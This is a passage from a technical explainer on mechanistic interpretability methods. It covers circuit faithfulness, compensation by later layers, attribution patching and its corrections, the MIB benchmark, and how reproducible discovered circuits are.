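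The circuit also includes only attention heads, and all the MLPs were left running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of them made the task impossible. The MLPs evidently do something necessary for the task that single knockouts did not reveal.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away, and the model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it checks the proposed algorithm on new inputs, which none of the three criteria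 do.

### Compensation by later layers

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes spare components useful. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups, but they can arise without it.

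The study used 1,209 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. For each layer, the researchers measured two things at the last token:

- the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer
- the loss in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, averaged over 15 such prompts

For most prompts and layers, the loss from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

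To find out why, they measured the direct effects of all later layers before and after the removal. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when the removed layer no longer raised it.

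When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more when the removed layer was early, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the MLPs. Some of the recovery therefore comes from one layer taking over from another, and some comes from components that normally lower the logit but lower it less when there is less to offset.

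Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a detailed example of the weakening kind. *Copy Suppression* (2023) shows that this head lowers the logit of a token when earlier components already predict it and it occurs in the text. If an experimenter removes a name mover that was promoting "Mary", head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less. This accounts for 39% of the compensation in one narrow task, and the paper concludes that several mechanisms are involved. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also suggests more than one mechanism. It found that removing a single head from GPT-2 small, two Pythia models or Llama-7B changed, to some extent, the contributions of roughly 40% of the neurons in the last MLP.

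Compensation by later layers lowers noising scores. If a layer adds 1 to the right answer's logit and later layers restore 0.7 when it is corrupted, its noising score is only 0.3, so it ranks below a layer that adds 0.4 without compensation. The amount restored varies between components, so no fixed correction can recover the order of their contributions before compensation.

For a component that writes to the output, the bias can be measured as follows:

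1. Corrupt the component, let everything after it compute freely and record the loss.
2. Corrupt it again with all later components held at their clean values. The loss is now the component's direct effect.
3. If the loss in step 2 is much larger, compare the later components' direct effects with and without the corruption to see which of them responded.

The comparison is uninformative for a component that acts mainly through others. An S-inhibition head itself writes little of the answer, so its direct effect would be small even without compensation. For such heads, the experimenter has to corrupt several components together.

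### Cross-interaction

Let Y(S) be the metric in a clean run with every component in the set S corrupted, and Y(∅) the metric with nothing corrupted. The loss from corrupting A alone is Y(∅) − Y(A), its noising effect. For two components,

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B) + X(A, B)

X(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A and B) − Y(∅)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call X the cross-interaction. It is the amount by which A's noising effect changes when B is corrupted, which equals the amount by which B's changes when A is corrupted. For the two MLPs on the greater-than task, X is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216.

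X is positive when each component matters more without the other, for example when one can replace the other, and negative when each matters less without the other, for example when one passes information to the other. X is +1 for an OR gate and −1 for an AND gate.

For a larger set C, the joint loss is the sum of the single losses plus a cross-interaction for every group T of two or more components:

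loss(C) = Σ loss(A) + Σ X(T)

X(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

The last sum is over all subsets R of T, including the empty set and T itself, and |T| is the number of components in T. Each single loss can be split further into a pure indirect effect and that component's interaction with its bypass, as in the previous section.

Testing pairs may not be enough. Suppose any one of three components can produce the answer by itself. Corrupting one or two of them has no effect, so all the single losses and pairwise cross-interactions are zero, and the whole effect is in the three-way term, which is 1. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million groups of two or more, too many to test. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping heads with the same apparent function and knocking out whole groups.

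### Knocking out the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treated the 26 IOI heads as one component and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small as a second. They used the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for the single heads, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts.

| Heads corrupted | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.68 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |

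Removing the circuit alone does more damage than removing every head, and it did so for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the two groups is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, which gives −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values.

When all the heads are corrupted, no information about "Mary" or "John" can reach the last token, so the model has no basis for favouring either name. The logit difference falls further when only the circuit is corrupted, which means that the remaining 118 heads favour "John". These heads help when the circuit is intact, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but they do harm when the circuit is corrupted, since corrupting them as well raises it by 1.08. One possible reason they then favour "John" is that it occurs twice in the sentence, and without the S-inhibition signal, heads that copy names may pick the more frequent one.

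The outside heads are therefore neither helpful nor harmful in themselves. A faithfulness test measures their effect only while the circuit is working.

Other tasks also have components that favour a wrong answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with up to 7 billion parameters choose the right number of closing brackets in code. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b ranked the correct option first almost every time, whereas the full model was right 96% of the time. Other components evidently sometimes outweigh this head. The researchers read the head's preference from its output without patching it, so the comparison shows what the head promotes.

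The same method can show which heads respond to the loss of the name movers. The table gives each head's noising effect with the three name movers intact and with all three corrupted.

| Head | Type | Name movers intact | Name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.11 | +0.10 |
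| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

Head 10.2 is a full backup, since it contributes little until the name movers are knocked out. Head 10.10 closely resembles a name mover but does not respond to the knockout at all. The largest change is in head 10.7, which goes from strongly opposing the right answer to slightly supporting it. This fits the account in *Copy Suppression* and suggests that much of the recovery after the knockout comes from reduced opposition. However, each effect in the table includes the head's influence on later heads, so the effects cannot be added together to break down the recovery.

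Cross-interactions can also distinguish heads that look alike when tested one at a time. The earlier heads (duplicate token, induction and previous token) and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with their bypass. But the cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head, as expected if the earlier heads supply the information that the S-inhibition heads use, and positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. For example, without S-inhibition head 8.6, the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 halves, from 1.25 to 0.62.

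### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers have long known that removing causes one at a time can give the wrong answer about what caused an event. In the simplest counterfactual account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller describes two situations where this account fails, and both have counterparts in neural networks.

Overdetermination occurs when several causes act at once and each alone would have been enough to produce the effect, as with the two rocks and the two neurons in the previous section. Mueller argues that redundancy is common in networks, since researchers can prune models or train smaller copies with little loss of performance. This evidence is indirect, because a part that can be removed may be unused rather than redundant.

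In pre-emption, one cause acts and a second would have acted if the first had failed. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's arrives, her throw is the cause, yet the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption. The fit is only approximate, since backup head 10.2 already contributes a little while the name movers are working.

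*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines preemption and overdetermination relative to a theory of causation, so different theories can classify the same case differently. For circuits, the practical issue is whether backups belong in the explanation. An explanation of how the model produced "Mary" on a normal run can leave out a head that was idle, but predicting what happens after the name movers are removed requires including it. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion fits the second, broader purpose, because it compares the circuit and the model under knockouts that never occur in ordinary use.

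### How the test changes the score

The same 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test, a faithfulness gap of 0.46, and about 61% in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test, a gap of 1.44. The main change was the replacement value. Wang and colleagues used average activations over many sentences with unrelated names, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the activations from one such sentence. The specific wrong names in a single sentence can compete with the right one, whereas averaging blurs them. The studies also corrupted different token positions, so the replacement value may not explain the whole difference.

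The result can also depend on whether the experimenter corrupts components (nodes) or the connections between them (edges). Suppose component B copies component A, the output is A + B, and A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A researcher proposes a circuit in which A acts only through B. Both A and B belong to this circuit, so corrupting all nodes outside it leaves the output at 2, and the circuit looks perfect. Corrupting all edges outside the circuit also corrupts the direct connection from A to the output, which lowers the output to 1. Edge patching is the stricter test here because it checks the proposed connections as well as the components.

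In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed such choices and found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. For instance, when heads outside the circuit keep their average activations, those activations still carry the information that the sentence is about people and that a name should come next. Setting them to zero removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it too. Two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the studies used the same replacement values, positions and type of patching.

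### Circuits with guarantees

A test on sampled activations leaves open whether slightly different values would break the circuit. Hadad and colleagues use software for neural network verification to rule this out over a continuous range. For a fixed image x, they consider every image z in which each pixel differs from x by at most a small amount ε. The components outside the circuit may take any set of activations that some such z produces. The guarantee is that

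|output of the circuit on x − output of the full model on x| ≤ δ

for all of these activations, where δ is a chosen tolerance. For classification, the output is the logit of the correct class.

To prove this, they connect two copies of the network. One runs on z and supplies the outside activations, while the other runs the circuit on x. The verifier then computes bounds on the output over the whole range of z. The algorithm starts from the full network and tries removing each component in turn, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee.

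They compared the results with circuits found by setting the components outside the circuit to zero or to their average, and checked how many of those circuits also met the guarantee.

| Task | Components in network | Average size of certified circuit | Zero-patched circuits that pass | Mean-patched circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 17.0 | 58% | 56% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 34.3 | 38% | 41% |
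| Small photographs | 72 filters | 65.6 | 46% | 33% |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.4 | 57% | 63% |

The certified circuits pass by construction. The percentages exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, from 2% for the aircraft task to 31% for the photographs. Finding a certified circuit took 3 to 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the others. For the photographs, the certified circuit contains about nine tenths of the network, so it does little to narrow down where the computation happens.

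The guarantee covers a much milder change than the corruptions used for IOI, because the activations outside the circuit come from nearly the same image. If ε were zero, they would equal the clean activations, and any set of components would pass, even an empty one. In the digit network, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size from 11 to 23 neurons. A certified circuit therefore keeps working under small variations in the patched values, but it may fail when those values come from an image of a different digit. The guarantee for each circuit also covers only a batch of three images, and current verifiers cannot handle networks the size of modern language models.

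## Estimating effects with gradients in large models

Exact patching also gets expensive as networks grow. Scoring k mediators on n prompts takes n × k patched runs, and k rises steeply with model size:

| Mediator | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 |
| Edges | 32,491 | Over 1.5 million |

The edge counts for GPT-2 come from Zhang and Wang (2026), *When Attribution Patching Lies*, and those for Llama come from Sun. Both treat a head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers. With 1,000 prompts, testing every head in Llama takes about a million runs, and testing every edge takes more than 1.5 billion. In their study of closing brackets, Rai and colleagues patched only attention heads because adding the neurons would have taken too much computation.

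### The linear estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), proposed estimating all the effects at once from the slope of the metric. Let f(m) be the metric in the corrupted run when the mediator has the value m and all later layers respond. The exact effect of restoring the mediator is f(M_clean) − f(M_corrupted). If f is close to a straight line between these two values, then

f(M_clean) − f(M_corrupted) ≈ (M_clean − M_corrupted) · ∇f(M_corrupted)

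The gradient ∇f contains one slope for each number in the activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, gives the slopes for every activation in one pass from the output back to the input. The procedure has three steps:

1. Do the usual clean and corrupted runs, saving all activations from both.
2. Run one backward pass from the metric through the corrupted run and save the gradient at every mediator.
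3. For each mediator, multiply the clean-minus-corrupted difference by the gradient, number by number, and add up the products.

A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes per prompt, however many mediators there are. Patching each head of GPT-2 XL separately at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces computation about 30,000-fold.

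The estimates are also additive, so the estimate for an MLP layer's output is the sum of the estimates for its neurons. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of an edge from component A to component B by multiplying the change in A's output by the gradient at B's input. Estimating a noising effect works the same way, with the gradient taken in the clean run.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

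Suppose the mediator is a single number x and the metric is Y = 10 / (1 + e^(−x)). This S-shaped curve flattens at both ends. An attention weight follows a curve of this shape when one attention score changes and the others stay fixed.

If restoring the mediator moves x from −1 to −0.5, Y rises by 1.09. The slope at −1 is 1.97, so the estimate is 0.5 × 1.97 = 0.98, which is 10% too low. If x moves from −6 to 2, Y rises by 8.78. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0247, so the estimate is 8 × 0.0247 = 0.20, which misses nearly the whole effect. The estimate is much more accurate here for the reverse patch, from 2 to −6. The slope at 2 is 1.05, so the estimated drop in Y is 8 × 1.05 = 8.40.

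On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Restoring a residual stream state replaces the entire vector, and the normalisation before each layer makes a linear estimate inaccurate for such a large change. For example, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) should give (0, 1) after normalisation, but the linear estimate gives (1, 1) because it adds the new direction without removing the old one.

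Attribution patching also estimates some heads poorly. Zhang and Wang found that head 4.11 had the seventh-largest exact effect in GPT-2 small on IOI with swapped names, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. (They call it a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues class it as a previous token head.) In a first screen, missing a component is worse than including a false positive, because exact runs on the shortlist can catch false positives but won't test components left off it.

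### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

AtP\*, a 2024 refinement, addresses two causes of missed components. One is saturated attention, which it addresses by handling the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, separately instead of relying on its ordinary gradient.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 2.9 through later heads. Its true effect is 0.1, but a 10% error in estimating either path changes the result by about 0.3. AtP\* drops parts of the gradient during the backward pass so that opposing paths are less likely to hide a component.

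Zhang and Wang tested their own implementation of the method on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M because they had no official code. The relative error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for MLP neurons. They list the method as requiring the same compute as plain attribution patching.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

If the slope at one end is misleading, the experimenter can average the slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean values. This technique is called integrated gradients. In the example with x from −6 to 2, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 8.87, compared with the exact value of 8.78.

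Doing this separately for each mediator takes more compute than exact patching. Ten points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes. EAP-IG, the version for edges, therefore changes all the activations together. It mixes the clean and corrupted token embeddings in several proportions, usually five, runs a forward and a backward pass on each mixture, and averages the gradients at every edge. A variant mixes activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

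EAP-IG moves the mediator and the bypass together, which changes what the score measures. In the earlier toy model Y = 2M + B + 3MB, the slope with respect to M is 2 + 3B. If M and B both rise steadily from 0 to 1, the average slope is 3.5, halfway between the denoising effect of 2 and the noising effect of 5. A mediator's EAP-IG score can therefore include part of its interaction with the bypass, even if the averaging is accurate.

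RelP (relevance patching, 2025) keeps the backward pass but replaces the gradients with other propagation coefficients. Zhang and Wang cite it as improving the faithfulness of discovered circuits, but leave it out of their main comparison because it works at a different granularity.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the clean-minus-corrupted difference, g for the gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives,

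effect ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

A second backward pass computes Hδ without building the matrix H, which brings the total compute to about three times that of plain attribution patching. For large patches, the method splits δ into several steps and applies the formula at each.

| Estimate in the S-curve example | x from −1 to −0.5 | x from −6 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 1.09 | 8.78 |
| Gradient only | 0.98 | 0.20 |
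| With curvature, one step | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| With curvature, five steps | 1.09 | 9.20 |

One step hardly helps with the large patch because at −6 the curve is almost straight as well as almost flat.

In real models, most of the error in the gradient estimates came from how later layers responded, rather than from the patched component's nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them far worse.

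The next table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, for the five heads with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

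The correction works well for IOI in two of the models but barely helps with factual recall. Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but for IOI in Pythia-410M the error rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35.

There is also a problem with the cost. Correcting one head by itself takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which is more than an exact patch of that head. The method saves computation only if one product Hδ serves many mediators. But then the correction for mediator i is

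½ δᵢ · (Hδ)ᵢ = ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ(j ≠ i) δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

and the last sum contains interactions with all the other mediators, which an isolated patch would not include. For a short list of suspect components, exact runs are cheaper and leave no approximation error.

### Learning the error from a few exact runs

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact runs to correct the estimates for components they do not patch. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

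1. Estimate all effects with attribution patching and sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Draw a small random sample from every group, patch those components exactly and record the errors.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error from the random sample to every estimate that remains unchecked.

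With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

The median error used in the correction needs to come from a random sample of components. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the components with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the overall error in eight of nine settings. The errors of strong components evidently don't predict those of ordinary ones well.

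This correction adds the same number to all unchecked estimates, which cannot change their order, so it improves the values more than it improves the shortlist. In Gemma-2-9B, checking only the largest estimates already found nearly all of the top ten neurons.

A second version learns a separate average error for each attention head from earlier prompts. For factual recall, it cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. Where it helped, it would need a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements use.

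### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

An accurate estimate for each component does not guarantee a good circuit, because components can interact. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore compares methods by the circuits they produce. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do.

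Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of them. Everything outside a circuit takes its value from a counterfactual input. With m for the logit difference, N for the full model and ∅ for the model with everything corrupted, the faithfulness of circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

The benchmark plots f against circuit size and calculates two areas. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. CPR can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, so a very high CPR does not mean that the circuit closely matches the model.

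The benchmark's largest circuit short of the full model contains half of the edges. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to that size would still score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, because the benchmark interpolates linearly between that size and the full model. Random rankings have CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75.

Later in 2025, a shared task invited new methods. The table shows selected baselines and two of the entries, with results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell lists CMD, then CPR.

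| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | Not run | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
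| Average of several methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | Not run | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edges with stable signs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.01 / 2.39 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

Among the original baselines, EAP-IG with mixed inputs did best on average. The fifth row is an average of three gradient methods and a trained pruning mask. The method in the last row drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign when the data are resampled, and changes how the circuit is assembled from the remaining edges.

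Zhang and Wang ran their five-step curvature correction on the public test set, in six combinations of model and task. It beat EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in every combination except IOI in Gemma-2. These scores use a separate correction for each edge, so they do not show how well the joint calculation, which needs less compute, would do.

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can locate a specific variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. On this track, directions trained with distributed alignment search did best, and sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

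### When the plain gradient finds no working circuit

On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP had a CPR of 0.26, compared with 1.21 for exact edge patching. A method that recovered nothing until its circuits contained more than half of the edges would score almost exactly the same as EAP. Unless high and low values at different circuit sizes cancelled out, the plain gradient failed to find working circuits on a task where exact effects did.

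EAP probably did poorly on CPR because it gave some important edges the wrong sign. According to Zhang and Wang, CPR circuits take the edges with the highest positive scores, whereas CMD circuits take those with the largest scores of either sign. EAP did much better on CMD, at 0.15, which suggests that it found many of the important edges. Averaging the gradient largely solved the problem, giving a CPR of 1.63.

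However, an approximation can outperform exact patching, as EAP-IG also did on multiple-choice questions with Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow. They also point to interactions between edges, some of which EAP-IG may capture.

### Screening with gradients, confirming with exact runs

Gradient methods are most useful for deciding which exact runs to do. The following procedure suits a model in which exact patching of every mediator is out of reach:

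1. **Screen everything with gradients.** Use EAP-IG for edges. For single components, take the gradient in both the corrupted and the clean run, since a component that is saturated in one may not be in the other. The second gradient estimates the noising effect, so the two scores can also differ because of an interaction.
2. **Patch the leading candidates exactly.** Include strong negative scores as well as positive ones, and check the sign of each effect.
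3. **Patch a random sample of the rest.** This shows how large the missed effects typically are, and the errors can supply a correction like that of Guided-AP.
4. **Patch whole layers exactly.** The estimates for a layer's neurons add up to the estimate for the layer's output. If an exact patch of that output gives a very different result, the estimates for that layer need more checking. In Llama-3.1-8B, this takes only 32 extra runs per prompt for the MLPs.

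The random sample can miss rare components. If none of 300 randomly chosen neurons has an important effect, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the unchecked neurons have one. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% is still more than 4,500 neurons. Extra exact runs should therefore test the components for which the linear estimate is least reliable, such as early MLPs and heads whose attention weights are close to 0 or 1 in the run that supplies the gradient.

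## Would the result come out the same again?

Patching one component on one prompt gives the same number every time. But a published result is usually a list of components, chosen by applying a rule to averages over many prompts. Repeating the study with other prompts would give slightly different averages and perhaps a very different list.

### Sources of variation

| What changes | What it can alter | How to measure it |
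|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A component's effect on one text | Standard deviation across prompts |
| The sample of prompts | The average effect | Standard error, or repeated resampling |
| The wording | Whether the average holds for other phrasings | The same experiment on paraphrases |
| The noise draw | The corrupted run | Several draws per prompt |
| The threshold | Which components make the list | Neighbouring thresholds |
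| The model | Whether the finding is general | The same experiment on other models |

More runs reduce only some of this variation. Suppose a study uses n prompts with m noise draws each. Let σ_p be the standard deviation of a component's effect between prompts, and σ_d the standard deviation between draws on one prompt. The standard error of the average effect is then

√(σ_p² / n + σ_d² / nm)

If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between prompts (σ_p) and 5 between draws on the same prompt (σ_d), 100 prompts with ten draws each give a standard error of 1.01 points. Using 1,000 prompts with one draw each takes the same 1,000 restored runs and reduces the standard error to 0.35 points.

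### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured how much exact effects vary across prompts by corrupting the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI and greater-than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, and for gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean.

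With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean still gives a standard error of only 1.6% of the mean.

They then used EAP-IG to search for whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. For each, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, datasets sampled from the original with replacement, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all. They also tried new datasets and paraphrases of the prompts. They compared two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one.

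| Resampling method | Average Jaccard index | Same, for the five model-task pairs reported for all three methods | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was generally lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference to it.

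Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. The comparison is hard to interpret, because in theory an average over a bootstrap sample varies about as much as an average over a fresh sample of the same size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits also disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the experiments probably differed in some other way.

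Some of the circuits were also very small. In a separate test of different settings, the IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned model had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. If a circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour, its instability is weak evidence that circuits which do reproduce it are unstable. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, by contrast, had a perfect Jaccard index of 1, probably because most searches returned a single edge.

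### How a threshold amplifies small changes

Suppose a search keeps the 100 edges with the highest average effects. Sixty edges are far above the rest, and another 80 have nearly equal effects, so tiny sampling errors determine which 40 of those 80 are kept. Two repetitions will then share the 60 strong edges and, on average, 20 of the others. Their Jaccard index is 80/120, or 0.67, although no score has changed by more than its sampling error.

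In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, circuit searches with different settings drew on the same small pool of edges but selected different subsets of it. They varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a few appeared in more than 80%.

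A threshold also affects the size of a circuit, and a difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings gave circuits with an overlap index of 0.086. One circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one.

Some of the instability comes from the gradient estimates rather than the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000. The circuits found with a method called CEAP were more alike across the samples than those found with EAP-IG, and were comparably faithful.

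Sun avoids choosing edges by computing the rank correlation between the scores of all edges, but still needs a threshold to decide how many different circuits a model has. Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand and scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on each. Grouping subtasks with correlations of at least 0.4 gave one family of circuits, and raising the threshold to 0.6 gave about five. As the threshold approached 1, every subtask became its own family.

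### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges do different things. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. They kept this rule fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. With three independently drawn datasets per condition and five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits.

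They used ACDC, an algorithm that corrupts edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. They then started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the other conditions.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain elsewhere (points) |
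|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Edges that looked specific to one band helped almost as much on the others, while the same number of random edges added at most 3 points. In a separate test, the researchers patched the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another from a different band. The four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

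The proposed explanation is redundancy. If either of two routes is enough, the algorithm can remove one but must then keep the other, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it keeps. On an independent measure of importance, the edges specific to one band mostly ranked near or below the cutoff, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well above it. That common core contained most of the previous token and induction heads that do the copying.

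Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorised table when given the other. In six models, knocking out attention heads or MLPs confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The Jaccard index between circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

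The circuits are still not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, but circuits found on common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger. On subject-verb agreement, they again found different edges with similar functions, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

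### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that one search does not identify a unique circuit, and both recommend repeating the search. They disagree about what the differences between the resulting circuits mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not generalise well to small changes in the data, but in the Pythia study, a circuit's accuracy on another dataset from the same band averaged 0.99 to 1.02 times its accuracy on its own dataset.

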